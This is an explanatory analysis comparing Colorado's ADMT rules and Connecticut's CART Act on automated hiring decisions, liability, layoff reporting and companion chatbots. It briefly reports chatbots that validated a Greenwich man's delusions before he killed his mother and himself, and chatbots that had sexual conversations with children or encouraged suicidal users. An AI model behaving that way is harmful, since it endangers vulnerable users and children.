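|---|---|
| 13 July | Informal comments close |
| 11 August | The department files its first draft |
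| 4 September | Last day for comments that could influence a revised draft |
| 23 September | Promised date for the revised draft |
| 6 October | The department issues the revised draft |
| 26 October | Public hearing, and last day for comments |
| 19 November | The department adopts the rules |

The department had invited comments on several open questions, including who should be responsible for what when an employer relies on a vendor's AI (Law Week Colorado, *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*). Some businesses thought the department had listened to them. In a September letter, the lenders' trade association AFSA thanked the department for its engagement and noted that the draft's response times matched California's (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules*, 2026).

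The adopted rules were still not final in early December, according to Staney. Colorado rules normally take effect at least 20 days after the state publishes them in its official register, so the state would have to publish these by 12 December for them to apply from 1 January. The act itself takes effect on 1 January regardless.

The most important change from the October draft is the wider presumption of material influence. Staney reports that a deployer has 15 days to answer a request for more information, about the same as the ten business days the August draft allowed for requests by email or post. The deadlines for human review and the ban on AI assistance are the same as in the August draft.

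### Whether businesses should have had more time

On 26 October, technology, banking and other business groups complained about the short time they had to prepare for Colorado's AI rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. They also thought the rules might conflict with existing laws.

Crenshaw asked that the duties in the rules begin at least 12 months after the final version is published. As alternatives, he suggested a grace period or staged dates, starting with the most important duties, such as human review. He also wanted the department to estimate what the rules would cost businesses. Under Colorado's procedure, anyone could have requested a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposal's publication.

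Attorney General Weiser kept the January date. In a letter accompanying the October draft, which Crenshaw quotes, the department wrote that he would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while businesses adapted. This is more lenient than the act, under which he could sue without offering a cure period if an employer knowingly sent its notices two days late. That violation would be intentional but hardly egregious, so the employer could expect the state to take no action.

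Crenshaw objected that the promise does not bind future decisions or define an egregious violation. He asked the department to delay the rules or, if it could not, to write the policy into them. He is right that businesses cannot rely on the promise, especially because Weiser cannot serve a third consecutive term. His successor takes office on 12 January 2027, before the first adverse-outcome notices are due, and could adopt a different policy immediately.

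The case for a full year's delay is weaker. Businesses have known their main duties since May, and the cure period gives them some extra time. If an employer rejects someone on 1 January, its notice is due by 31 January. Even if the attorney general sent a notice of violation the next day, an employer that had made an honest mistake would have until 2 April to fix it. The 12-month delay that the Chamber wanted would also apply only to the rules, so businesses would still have to follow the act from January, but without the rules' examples or guidance on how to rebut the presumption.

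A shorter delay, covering only some details, seems more reasonable. The department adopted its rules only six weeks before the act takes effect, whereas California finalised its regulations more than 15 months before businesses had to comply. Colorado could have enforced the act's basic duties from January, so that rejected applicants still received their notices, and allowed a few more months for requirements that appear only in the rules, such as the August draft's requirement to send each notice by two methods.

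A court order may give businesses more time. Staney reports that the order suspends enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules in xAI's lawsuit, although the court issued it when the lawsuit concerned the 2024 Act.

### Suing for discrimination

Only the attorney general can enforce the ADMT Act, but someone who believes that a covered system led to unlawful discrimination can sue under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act or another existing law. Section 6-1-1707 of the ADMT Act covers how a court divides fault between the deployer and the developer.

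The applicant for the accounts assistant job might argue that the software's treatment of career gaps excludes more women than men, because women more often take time off to care for relatives. Suppose 100 women and 100 men applied, and the top 20 included 6 women and 14 men. Women would be less than half as likely as men to get an interview. This difference could be due to chance, so she would also want to see results from the vendor's other customers.

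Colorado normally requires a person to file a charge with the state's Civil Rights Division within 300 days before suing over employment discrimination. An applicant rejected on 1 March 2027 would have until 26 December to file.

The applicant could sue the employer, but whether she could sue the vendor is less certain. Under the Colorado law, a developer "may be held liable" in a discrimination case, but the law creates no new private right of action. The vendor could argue that existing law does not apply to it because it did not employ her or decide whether to interview her. She could reply that the provision would have little purpose if developers were never liable. Her argument seems better, but a court might still require her to show that an older statute covers the vendor's conduct.

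If she sues only the employer, the employer can try to bring the vendor into the case under Colorado's ordinary court rules. It would have good reason to, because the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility, though the act does not give a formula. The employer's share would probably rise if it had ignored the vendor's warning that the software handled career gaps badly, and the vendor's share would rise if it had known about the problem and concealed it.

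A developer is liable only if its system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used the system in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Advertising a use is enough to meet the second condition, so a vendor that advertises its tool as a way to "read 20 résumés instead of 200" could not easily escape liability by pointing to a line in the manual that tells employers to read every résumé.

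### Dividing a $100,000 award

Suppose the applicant wins and the court awards her $100,000. The court finds the employer 70% at fault for rejecting 180 people without reading their résumés, and the vendor 30% at fault because its software misread career gaps. The employer owes her $70,000 and the vendor $30,000.

If the vendor has gone bankrupt, she may receive only $70,000. Under joint and several liability, which legislators argued about in 2025, she could have collected the full amount from the employer. The ADMT Act does not create such liability but leaves it in place where existing law permits it. The court can reduce her award for her own mistakes, such as a confusing résumé layout, only if existing law already allows this.

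The result changes if the employer used the software for something the vendor never intended. If the vendor designed, advertised and sold the tool only to match existing staff with training courses, and the employer used it to rank job applicants, the vendor would owe nothing. The employer would probably owe the full $100,000, although the act does not specify what happens to the vendor's share.

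| Situation | Employer owes | Vendor owes | Applicant is likely to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor sold the tool for ranking applicants | $70,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| The same, but the vendor is bankrupt | $70,000 | $30,000 | $70,000, unless existing law makes the employer liable for the rest |
| The vendor sold the tool only for choosing training courses | Probably $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 |

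These rules apply only to suits under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. If she sued under federal law, federal rules would determine who was liable and for how much.

### Contracts that shift liability

Software contracts often contain an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's legal losses. The employer's contract might require it to "indemnify the vendor against all discrimination claims arising from use of the software." Without the ADMT Act, the vendor could use this clause to recover its $30,000 from the employer. The employer would then pay the whole $100,000, even though the court found the vendor partly to blame.

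The act voids an indemnity clause if it protects a company from damages for its own part in discrimination under Colorado law. The ban applies whether the clause protects the vendor or the customer, so a vendor cannot attract customers by promising to pay their share of damages. It also covers clauses that merely have the "effect" of an indemnity, which should prevent companies from avoiding the ban by calling the payment something else.

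There is an exception for unintended uses. If the employer used the training-course tool to rank applicants, the vendor could enforce the indemnity as long as it had met its own documentation duties under the act. The vendor would owe the applicant nothing, but if it had spent $25,000 on lawyers to establish that, it could recover the money from the employer.

Companies can still insure themselves against discrimination claims, so an insurer could pay the vendor's $30,000. The act also does not void indemnities for other kinds of loss. For example, an employer could ask its vendor to cover any penalty resulting from the vendor's failure to explain a score, because that penalty would be for a disclosure violation, not discrimination. Putting this indemnity in a separate clause would be safer, since a court might strike out an entire clause that also covered discrimination.

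## How Connecticut's law passed

The Connecticut Senate passed a broad AI bill by 32 votes to 4 in May 2025, and another by the same margin in April 2026. The same four Republicans voted no both times. The first bill died in the House of Representatives after Governor Lamont threatened to veto it. The second became the CART Act, which included several of Lamont's proposals.

Both bills came from Senator James Maroney, a Democrat who co-chairs the legislature's General Law Committee.

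### Maroney's earlier bills

Lamont signed Maroney's first AI bill in 2023. It required the state government to disclose its own use of AI and passed easily, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*

In 2024 Maroney turned to private companies' use of AI. His bill aimed to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Senate Democrats passed it on a party-line vote, but the House never voted on it, at Lamont's urging. Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* reports that the bill became a model for other states, including Colorado, whose 2024 Act was partly based on it.

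Maroney tried again in 2025 with Senate Bill 2. The original text required developers and deployers to carry out impact assessments and take other steps against algorithmic discrimination. On the morning of 14 May, the day of the Senate vote, he announced a version that replaced these duties with protection from punitive damages for companies that followed a recognised framework for governing AI. By late evening he had removed the sections altogether to win Republican votes.

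What remained of the bill was mainly about transparency. Companies would have had to tell people when they used AI to make a consequential decision, but people could have appealed only if the decision relied on wrong data. CT Mirror (2025) reports that Senator Gary Winfield, a Democrat from New Haven, voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it". Maroney apologised to him during the debate.

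These concessions won over seven of the 11 Republican senators but not the governor. They reduced what companies would have to do, but Lamont also worried about Connecticut acting before other states. He feared a "patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut's would be among the strictest. His chief innovation officer, Daniel O'Keefe, argued that a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first to regulate AI. House Speaker Matt Ritter tended to agree, telling reporters "I think we're too small", according to Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill*. The Senate's majority was large enough to override a veto, but an override would also have required two-thirds of the House, and Ritter never called a vote.

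Legislators achieved some of Maroney's aims through other legislation that year. They made it a crime to share fake intimate images of a real person without consent and funded an online AI academy. A new privacy law let people opt out of some automated decisions, including those about housing and insurance, and question the results.

### The governor's own proposals

In January 2026 Lamont still preferred national standards and did not want "little Connecticut" to act alone. But Hartford Business Journal's *Lamont proposes bill to protect kids from AI ‘chatbots’* reports that he also saw little sense in the federal government setting no rules while blocking states from setting their own. His solution was to "start with the kids". In February he proposed safety rules for companion chatbots and a regulatory sandbox to attract AI companies. He also sponsored a bill on minors' use of social media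 with Attorney General William Tong and the General Law Committee.

Maroney had changed his approach too. He told CT Mirror (2026) in December 2025 that he wanted to look at "more the use than the technology". On 5 February he and Tong announced proposals on data privacy, chatbots and children's safety online. Maroney's new bill, Senate Bill 5 (SB 5), set no general duties for high-risk systems. Its rules on automated decisions by businesses covered only employment, although in 2025 he had said that more than half of large landlords used AI to screen tenants. The 2025 privacy law covers some of the decisions that SB 5 left out.

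By March legislators had several overlapping bills:

| Bill | Main backers | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 4 | Maroney and Tong | Data brokers and consumer privacy | Became a separate law |
| SB 5 | Maroney and Tong | Chatbots, employment software, frontier developers, training and other subjects | Became the CART Act |
| SB 86 | Lamont | Companion chatbots, the sandbox and public data for AI | Maroney added parts to SB 5 |
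| HB 5037 | Lamont, Tong and the General Law Committee | Minors on social media | Maroney added parts to SB 5 |
| SB 435 | Labor and Public Employees Committee | Employers' use of automated decisions | No Senate vote |

### From the committee to the Senate

The General Law Committee held a hearing on SB 5 on 4 March and approved a revised version on 16 March. The Judiciary and Appropriations committees approved it in April.

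On 21 April Maroney introduced a "strike-all" amendment, which replaced the bill's entire text and added the governor's proposals on social media and the sandbox. CT Mirror (2026) wrote that the changes seemed designed to win Lamont's support. His office responded that the bill "provides helpful clarity", a much warmer reaction than in 2025.

The amendment also changed the employment rules. The committee's version had let people examine and correct third-party data that an employer used in a decision about them, and had made anti-bias testing a defence against discrimination claims. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association, the state's main business lobby, summarised the amended bill in *Senate Passes Sweeping AI Mandates* (2026). The summary lists several notices but no right to correct data, and it describes testing as something courts may consider, not something that removes liability.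 The amendment therefore seems to have helped employers by dropping the right to correct data, and workers by weakening the testing defence.

Several Republicans complained that they had no time to read the new text. Senator Rob Sampson said it was the third or fourth strike-all amendment in about 24 hours. He may have been right, since the Connecticut General Assembly's record lists three amendments, the last of which the Senate adopted. The bill was more than 70 pages long, and Paul Cicarella, the committee's senior Republican senator, spent the first hour of debate asking Maroney what most of it meant before voting for it. The complaint applies mainly to the Senate, because the House had ten days to study the same text.

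Supporters relied heavily on cases of harm from chatbots. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Passage of Bill to Protect Residents from AI Harms* (2026) cites a man in Greenwich who killed his mother and himself after a chatbot repeatedly validated his delusions.

### Who lobbied on SB 5

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on SB 5 summarises the testimony from the March hearing. It gives each group's position but not what the group spent on lobbying.

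Three technology trade groups opposed the bill. CCIA called its framework unworkable, objected to the definitions of a frontier developer and an AI companion, and asked legislators to pause. NetChoice argued that parts of the bill were unconstitutionally vague and that age checks raised free-speech concerns, and it wanted legislators to pass only the workforce measures. The Chamber of Progress said the protections for minors would encourage companies to collect more data to verify users' ages. The report names no major AI developer as an opponent, though CCIA and NetChoice represent large technology companies.

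Two smaller companies supported the bill. Easie, which helps businesses adopt AI, liked its focus on employment, and VRSim, which makes virtual-reality training systems, liked its help for companies testing new products. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, asked legislators to give outside verifiers a formal role. The Senate's version included a pilot programme for up to five verifiers.

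Most other business groups objected mainly to the employment rules. They included CBIA and associations representing restaurants, banks, hospitals, private colleges and providers of care for older people. CBIA argued that state law already protected employees, and asked for narrower definitions, more time and an exemption for small businesses. A cable and telecommunications association wanted a cure period. The American Staffing Association said its members could not explain decisions to rejected applicants or let people opt out of automated screening.

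Business groups got some of what they wanted. Employers' notice duties do not begin until October 2027, and the attorney general may offer a cure period until the end of that year. In early April, CBIA's Chris Davis welcomed the "more targeted approach" of the year's bills, but after the Senate vote CBIA said SB 5 would impose "costly new compliance obligations".

Unions generally supported SB 5 but wanted a stronger version. The Connecticut AFL-CIO asked for impact assessments before employers used the software, human review of every AI decision, and a private right of action. Legislators added none of these for private employers. Connecticut Voices for Children, an advocacy group, also wanted a private right of action. It warned that chatbot companies could exploit wording that limited their duties to "reasonably foreseeable" harm.

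Parents' groups and digital-rights organisations also opposed the governor's social-media proposals. They argued that parents, not the state, should supervise children online, and that a platform can only identify minors by checking every user's age. Legislators replied that companies would delete the information immediately after each check. Deleting it would reduce the harm from a later data breach, but adults would still have to prove their age.

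### The unions' stronger bill

SB 435 would have given unions more of what they wanted. The bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), would have required employers to get an independent bias audit before using software in employment decisions, and another every year. If an audit found a disparate impact on a protected group, the employer could have kept using the software only after making corrections that the state's labour commissioner approved.

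The bill would also have required human review of every employment decision in which an employer used the software. Workers, applicants and unions acting for them could have sued over violations. The developer and the employer would have been jointly and severally liable, under the same rule that technology companies had resisted in Colorado in 2025.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) on SB 435 records support from the AFL-CIO, several other unions and the ACLU of Connecticut. Andrew Yackel, a Teamsters organiser, said cameras recorded his members' faces throughout their shifts and sent scores to a dashboard the members could not see. Council 4 (2026), a public-employee union, also wanted employers to be required to bargain over AI.

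Tanya Hughes, the director of the state's civil-rights commission, made perhaps the best argument for the audits. She said courts often look for intent to discriminate, a test that is hard to apply to software. An audit examines results instead, so it could find discrimination that nobody intended.

CBIA said SB 435 would be the most extensive framework of its kind in the country and expose employers to lawsuits over technicalities. The bill's breadth was a problem because it defined employment decisions to include scheduling and assigning duties. A shop that used software to plan shifts would have needed an audit and a person to review each schedule.

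The Connecticut Hospital Association objected that hospitals cannot give auditors data that only their vendors hold. The bill required developers to give employers the information needed for notices and explanations, but not the information needed for audits. The audit duty began on 1 October 2026, but the labour commissioner had until 1 January 2027 to define "disparate impact". Commissioner Dante Bartolomeo said her department had no AI experts and would need money to hire them.

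The labour committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 4, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Vote Tally Sheet* (2026). The bill reached the Senate's calendar on 20 April, the day before the Senate passed SB 5. FastDemocracy's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026) shows it still there, without a vote, on 4 May, two days before the session ended.

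SB 5 included a provision from the labour committee on automated employment decisions. It also requires some employers to report whether layoffs are related to AI. The AFL-CIO had wanted the state to collect this data by asking people who claim unemployment benefits, which would also have covered layoffs too small to require a formal notice.

### The House vote and the signing

The House passed SB 5 without further changes on 1 May, by 131 votes to 17. All 17 opponents were Republicans (Keating, 2026, *CT adding artificial intelligence regulations*). Other Republicans supported the bill, and several said legislators had dealt with many of their worries about small businesses. Dave Rutigliano, the senior House Republican on the General Law Committee, called it "a good first step".

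CT Mirror (2026) attributes the House's change of position to the agreement between Lamont and Maroney. Lamont had let Maroney add the governor's proposals to SB 5, so they would pass or fail together with the AI rules Lamont had previously opposed.

Lamont signed the bill on 27 May, according to the legislature's record. Some accounts give the date as 2 June because he held a public ceremony that day. His office announced the signing the same day in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). He said the law struck a good balance between protecting children, treating workers fairly and promoting innovation, and that Connecticut could "no longer wait for Washington". WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* reports that he had realised how little the federal government and social-media companies were doing.

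Federal inaction explains only part of his change of mind, since Congress had not regulated AI in 2025 either. The new bill included his own proposals and avoided general duties on high-risk systems. Connecticut would also no longer be the first state to regulate chatbots, since the Future of Privacy Forum lists eight other states with chatbot laws.

Some critics still thought the state had acted too soon. Senate Minority Leader Stephen Harding said regulation "should be done at the federal level", although he was not among the four senators who voted no. In the House, Tina Courpas worried that Connecticut would lose companies to other states. Bill Buckbee, who had used AI to write his questions for the debate, doubted that Connecticut could do much to regulate the internet and said the effort to protect children felt "more like theater".

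Other critics thought legislators had done too little for workers. Unions had asked for a private right of action because they doubted that the attorney general could enforce the employment rules alone. Winfield's objection to the 2025 bill still applies in part. SB 5 makes clear that using software is no defence to a claim of employment discrimination, but it does not require employers to test the software for bias.

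## Connecticut's rules on AI in hiring and layoffs

Connecticut's rules on automated employment decisions mainly require advance notice. Before an employer uses certain software to decide whether to hire, promote or dismiss someone, it must tell that person in writing, but it does not have to explain the decision afterwards. The notice rules cover software that employers deploy from 1 October 2027. Since 1 October 2026, employers have also been barred from using the software as a defence against a discrimination complaint, and those planning mass layoffs have had to tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI.

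### Which tools and decisions the act covers

Connecticut's law defines "automated employment-related decision technology" as any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a prediction, ranking or score, that is a "substantial factor" in an employment-related decision. As in Colorado, the technology does not have to involve AI.

A factor is substantial if it "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision about an individual in the state. The act does not define "meaningfully", and Connecticut's attorney general, unlike Colorado's, has no instructions to write rules on the subject. The test applies to each decision about an individual. If an employer uses a software score only to break ties between equally good candidates, the score settles who gets the job in those cases, even though the employer could argue that it hardly matters to its hiring as a whole.

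The covered decisions are those to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, to renew their employment, or to select them for training or an apprenticeship, as well as decisions on tenure and the terms of employment. Legislators excluded decisions about:

- scheduling and planning;
- productivity monitoring;
- workplace health and safety; and
- minor changes to a person's tasks, responsibilities, hours or assignments.

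The exclusion for productivity monitoring could lead to disputes. If a warehouse's software counts the parcels each worker packs and the manager dismisses the slowest, the employer might argue that the dismissal was a decision about productivity monitoring. The attorney general could reply that the law lists dismissals as covered decisions and excludes only decisions about the monitoring itself, such as whom to monitor. This reading seems better, because many dismissals for poor performance depend on some kind of monitoring. An employer like the one whose cameras the Teamsters organiser described to legislators could still score workers all day without a notice, as long as it did not use the scores to discipline or dismiss anyone.

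Spreadsheets, databases and other ordinary software are exempt only if they do not make or materially influence an employment decision. A recruiter who sorts applicants in a basic spreadsheet and interviews the top 20 may therefore be using covered technology in Connecticut, though not in Colorado. The state's main business lobby had requested an exemption for small businesses, but the act does not include one.

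### What developers and employers must disclose

Under section 8 of the act, a developer must give the employer all the information the employer needs for its own notices. This applies only if the developer advertised, configured, sold or licensed the tool to materially influence employment decisions, or contracted for that use. An employer that ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot would probably have to write its notices without the developer's help.

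Section 9 covers tools that are meant to interact with applicants or employees, such as a chatbot that conducts first interviews. The employer must make sure people are told in plain language that they are dealing with automated employment-related decision technology, unless a reasonable person would find this obvious. An applicant may recognise a chatbot without realising that it is scoring her answers, so the exception probably applies only if the scoring is obvious too.

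Section 10 is the most demanding. Before making a decision, the employer must give each applicant or employee a written notice containing six items. The table shows what an employer might write if it used software to rank applicants for a job as an accounts assistant.

| Required information | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| That the employer has deployed the technology | "We use automated technology to help us choose whom to interview." |
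| Its purpose and the nature of the decision | "It ranks all applicants. We interview the 20 with the highest scores." |
| Its trade name | "The software is called ExampleRank." |
| The categories of personal data, and how the employer will assess them | "It looks at your work history and qualifications, and gives more points for longer bookkeeping experience." |
| The sources of the data | "The data comes from your résumé and from a company that supplies job histories." |
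| The employer's contact information | "You can contact our hiring team by email or telephone." |

The fourth item could help applicants most. An applicant who knows that the software counts years of bookkeeping can make the dates on her résumé clearer. But the act sets no minimum time between the notice and the decision, so an employer could send the notice after she has applied, when it is too late to change her résumé. The act also does not specify whether an employer must name its data sources or only describe them. Business groups have disputed the same question in Colorado.

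Developers and employers can withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the person concerned that they are withholding something and on what basis.

A developer can take on the employer's duties under sections 9 and 10 through a binding contract that clearly states which duties it assumes. This could suit both companies if the developer runs the website where people apply, because it can show everyone the notice there and already knows how its software works. The act makes the employer's duties subject to such a contract, which suggests that the attorney general would have to pursue the developer if it failed to send the notices. A vague promise to "support compliance" would probably leave the duties with the employer.

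The rules may not cover tools that employers were already using before the start date. The employer's duties apply if it deploys a tool "on or after October 1, 2027", and to deploy means to put into use. An employer that starts using its software in September 2027 could argue that it never has to send a notice. The attorney general could reply that section 10 refers to deploying a tool "to generate any output" for a decision, so each new hiring round counts as a deployment. The employer's argument fits the definition better, but it would let companies avoid the rules for years by adopting tools early.

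### What the act does not require

Sections 7 to 12 of the act do not require a private employer to test its software, give rejected applicants reasons, let them correct their data, offer them a human review or keep records of its notices. Some law firms' summaries of the act mention risk assessments, correction of data or appeals, but these sections contain no such provisions.

The act requires impact assessments from state agencies, but not from private employers. Under section 38, a state agency that acquires AI technology must complete an impact assessment, submit it to the Commissioner of Administrative Services and publish it at least 60 days before using the technology. A state agency that bought the résumé software might therefore need an assessment, but a private company would not. The act also lists "risk assessments" among the subjects for a legislative working group and a group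 of academic fellows to study.

### Discrimination complaints

Section 13 amends Connecticut's fair employment law, which lets applicants file their own complaints with the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities. An employer accused of discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic cannot cite its use of automated employment-related decision technology as a defense. Section 14 makes the same change for sexual orientation and civil union status.

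"The software did it" was probably never a good defence, since the employer chose to use the software. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says courts are letting claims against vendors proceed, as in a case against the software company Workday, but "that doesn't take the employer off the hook". The CART Act has no rule like Colorado's for dividing fault between employers and vendors. An applicant could try to hold a vendor liable under an existing ban on aiding a discriminatory practice, which applies to "any person, whether an employer or an employee or not", but a court might require her to show that the vendor knew about the discrimination.

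The commission or a court may also consider evidence of anti-bias testing, including its quality, scope, recency and results, and the employer's response. The law firm Paul Hastings reads this as mainly concerning disparate-impact claims, in which a practice that seems neutral disadvantages one group more than another. Law and the Workplace's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) says this gives employers an incentive to test their tools before using them, or to buy tools that the developer has tested.

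The incentive works only for employers that act on the results. Suppose a test shows that the software selects 6% of women and 14% of men. If the employer fixes the problem and tests again, the evidence should help it, but if it changes nothing, a rejected applicant could use the same test against it. The act does not require testing, so an employer that expects a bad result may prefer not to test, though it would then have no such evidence to offer.

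### Enforcement and the three-month cure period

Violations of sections 8 to 11 are unfair or deceptive trade practices, and only the attorney general can sue over them. Connecticut's consumer-protection statute allows civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation, a quarter of the usual maximum in Colorado. Section 35 requires the attorney general to use the office's existing budget to appoint a technology fellow, who will help the office understand AI. The fellowship programme ends in June 2029.

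For violations that occur by 31 December 2027, the attorney general may give a business 60 days to fix the problem before suing. The sections formally took effect on 1 October 2026, but the main duties apply only to tools that employers deploy from 1 October 2027, so the chance to fix violations of those duties covers only the last three months of 2027. The attorney general could still offer the 60 days in February 2028 for a violation that occurred on 20 December 2027.

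Even during those three months, the attorney general does not have to offer a cure, whereas Colorado's usually must.

It is also unclear how an employer could cure a missing notice, because the notice must come before the decision. A late notice would tell a rejected applicant about the software but would not give her another chance at the job. The attorney general might accept a new decision made after a proper notice, or might conclude that no cure is possible and sue immediately. From 2028 the act provides no cure period for new violations, though the attorney general can still send a warning first.

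### Layoff notices since October 2026

Connecticut's layoff rule adds a question to an existing federal process. Under the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, employers with at least 100 full-time workers must give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page, this includes closing a site or unit where at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs, cutting 50 to 499 jobs if they make up at least 33% of a site's workforce, or cutting 500 or more jobs.

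Since 1 October 2026, employers that file these notices must also tell the state whether their planned job cuts are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change". The act does not require them to tell the workers.

An insurer that dismisses 60 claims handlers because software now reads the claims should clearly answer yes. The answer is less obvious if a company cuts 60 jobs to pay for AI equipment that does not replace those workers. A company that loses customers to a rival's AI product can probably answer no, because the question seems to be about the employer's own technology.

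A simple yes would not show whether the cause was AI or a new packing machine. The state's labour commissioner could solve this by asking for more detail on the form. In late November 2026, though, the department's WARN page did not list AI among the things a notice should contain. Section 26, which creates the duty, specifies no penalty for a missing or false answer and does not class one as an unfair trade practice.

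There is little evidence yet of how employers are answering. *Cannondale to close HQ in Wilton, lay off 143* (Larkin, 2026) reports that the bicycle maker's parent company notified the department in October 2026 that it would close Cannondale's US headquarters in Wilton. The company is consolidating its US operations in Santa Cruz, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Cannondale is closing Connecticut offices, moving to California* (2026). WLAD's *Two Connecticut Companies Announce More Than 200 Job Cuts* reports that S&S Worldwide, an arts and crafts supplier in Colchester, is cutting 70 jobs because of business circumstances. Neither company's stated reason involves AI, but companies may give the state different reasons than they give the public. Giella's comparison of state rules, published on 3 December, mentions no Connecticut notice that cites AI.

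### New York's experience

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI in mass layoffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). In March 2025 its labour department added a checkbox to the state's layoff form. Employers report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if it did, name the technology (National Law Review, 2026).

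In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked the box. The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools (HR Grapevine, *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*, 2026).

Companies have been more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, attributes 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 to AI, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 by the same point in 2025. These figures may be too high, since a company can impress investors by presenting ordinary cuts as part of an AI strategy. But New York's count of zero out of more than 160 companies seems too low. An employer gains nothing by ticking the state's box, has to name the technology if it does, and may face awkward questions from its staff.

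Goldfarb blames a lack of guidance on which layoffs count as AI-related and whether employers have to answer. Without that guidance, Goldfarb says, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Gutstein and Uddin (2025) describe the box as mandatory in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. Deciding which layoffs count is harder, because most have several causes.

Connecticut's question has the advantages of naming AI explicitly and being in a statute, whereas New York's is only on a form. However, New York's rules cover layoffs of as few as 25 full-time employees if they make up at least 33% of the staff at a site, so Connecticut will miss many smaller layoffs. Neither state's question covers jobs that disappear because an employer stops hiring.

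Connecticut's legislators seem to have expected to need better data. Section 29 requires an institute at the University of Connecticut to report by 1 January 2027 on ways to track AI-related layoffs and on AI's effects on entry-level jobs. The state could also learn from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on 30 September 2026 on mass layoffs caused by AI or other automated technology. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that the law requires additional disclosures about these layoffs. From July 2027, California employers will have to make the disclosures to the workers, and the state will publish quarterly totals.

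### A résumé-ranking tool in the two states

Suppose an employer in Hartford starts using a tool on 4 October 2027 to rank 200 applicants for a job as an accounts assistant. As in the Colorado example, a recruiter interviews the top 20 and never reads the other 180 résumés.

The act covers the tool because its ranking determined who got an interview. The vendor sells the tool for this purpose, so the vendor must give the employer the information for its notices. The applicants only upload their résumés, which probably does not count as interacting with the tool, so section 9 would not apply. But all 200 applicants must receive the six-item notice before the recruiter chooses whom to interview. If the employer had used the tool this way in March 2027, Connecticut would not have required any notice, although Colorado's rules would already have applied in Colorado.

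Suppose one of the 180 is the applicant who had three years of bookkeeping experience but was credited by the software with only one. In Colorado, she could learn of the mistake from her rejection notice, correct it and ask for a human review. In Connecticut, the employer can send her a one-sentence rejection. She knows from the first notice that experience counts in her favor, but she may never learn that the tool miscounted hers. Even if she suspects the error and writes to the hiring team, the act does not require a reply.

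If the recruiter reads all 200 résumés with the scores beside them, a Colorado employer would have to rebut the presumption that the scores materially influenced the decision. Connecticut has no such presumption, so its attorney general would probably have to prove that the scores changed an outcome. Few employers should rely on this difference, because they must send the notice before they know how much the recruiter will depend on the scores.

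| Subject | Connecticut | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tools deployed from 1 October 2027 | Decisions made from 1 January 2027 |
| Influence required | Output meaningfully alters the outcome | Output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome |
| Notice before the decision | Written notice to each person, with six items | Short notice; a prominent public one is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Not required | Within 30 days |
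| Correction of data | Not required | Yes |
| Human review | Not required | If commercially reasonable |
| Records of compliance | Not required | Three years |
| Cure period | Optional, for violations up to the end of 2027 | Required if a cure is possible, with exceptions; expires in 2030 |
| Discrimination cases | Software is no defence; anti-bias testing may count as evidence | Software is no defence; employer and vendor share fault |
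| Mass layoffs | Employer tells the state whether they are related to AI | No such duty in the ADMT Act |

An employer that hires in both states could probably give all applicants the same notice before it makes a decision, if the notice included Connecticut's six items and explained how to get more information. It would need a separate notice for people it rejected in Colorado. Sending that second notice to rejected applicants in Connecticut would take little extra work, but the notice might give them evidence for a discrimination complaint, so many employers will probably send it only where the law requires it.

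## Chatbot rules in both states

From 1 January 2027 both states will regulate chatbots that people talk to for company or emotional support. Connecticut's rules are in sections 4 to 6 of the CART Act. Colorado's are in a separate law, House Bill 26-1263, which the attorney general calls the Chatbot Safety Act. Governor Polis signed it on 29 May 2026.

Legislators in both states were responding to reports of chatbots that had sexual conversations with children or encouraged suicidal users. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits, many involving children, against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots.

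### Which chatbots Connecticut covers

The Connecticut General Assembly defines an AI companion mainly by what it can do. A companion must communicate in ordinary language, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be able to sustain a relationship across several conversations. A general-purpose assistant therefore probably counts if it remembers earlier conversations, even if most people use it for recipes and homework, but probably doesn't if it keeps no memory between them.

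The act excludes:

- chatbots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research, education or financial services, if nobody markets them as companions;
- video-game chatbots that discuss only the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex;
- smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship or tend to create emotional attachment;
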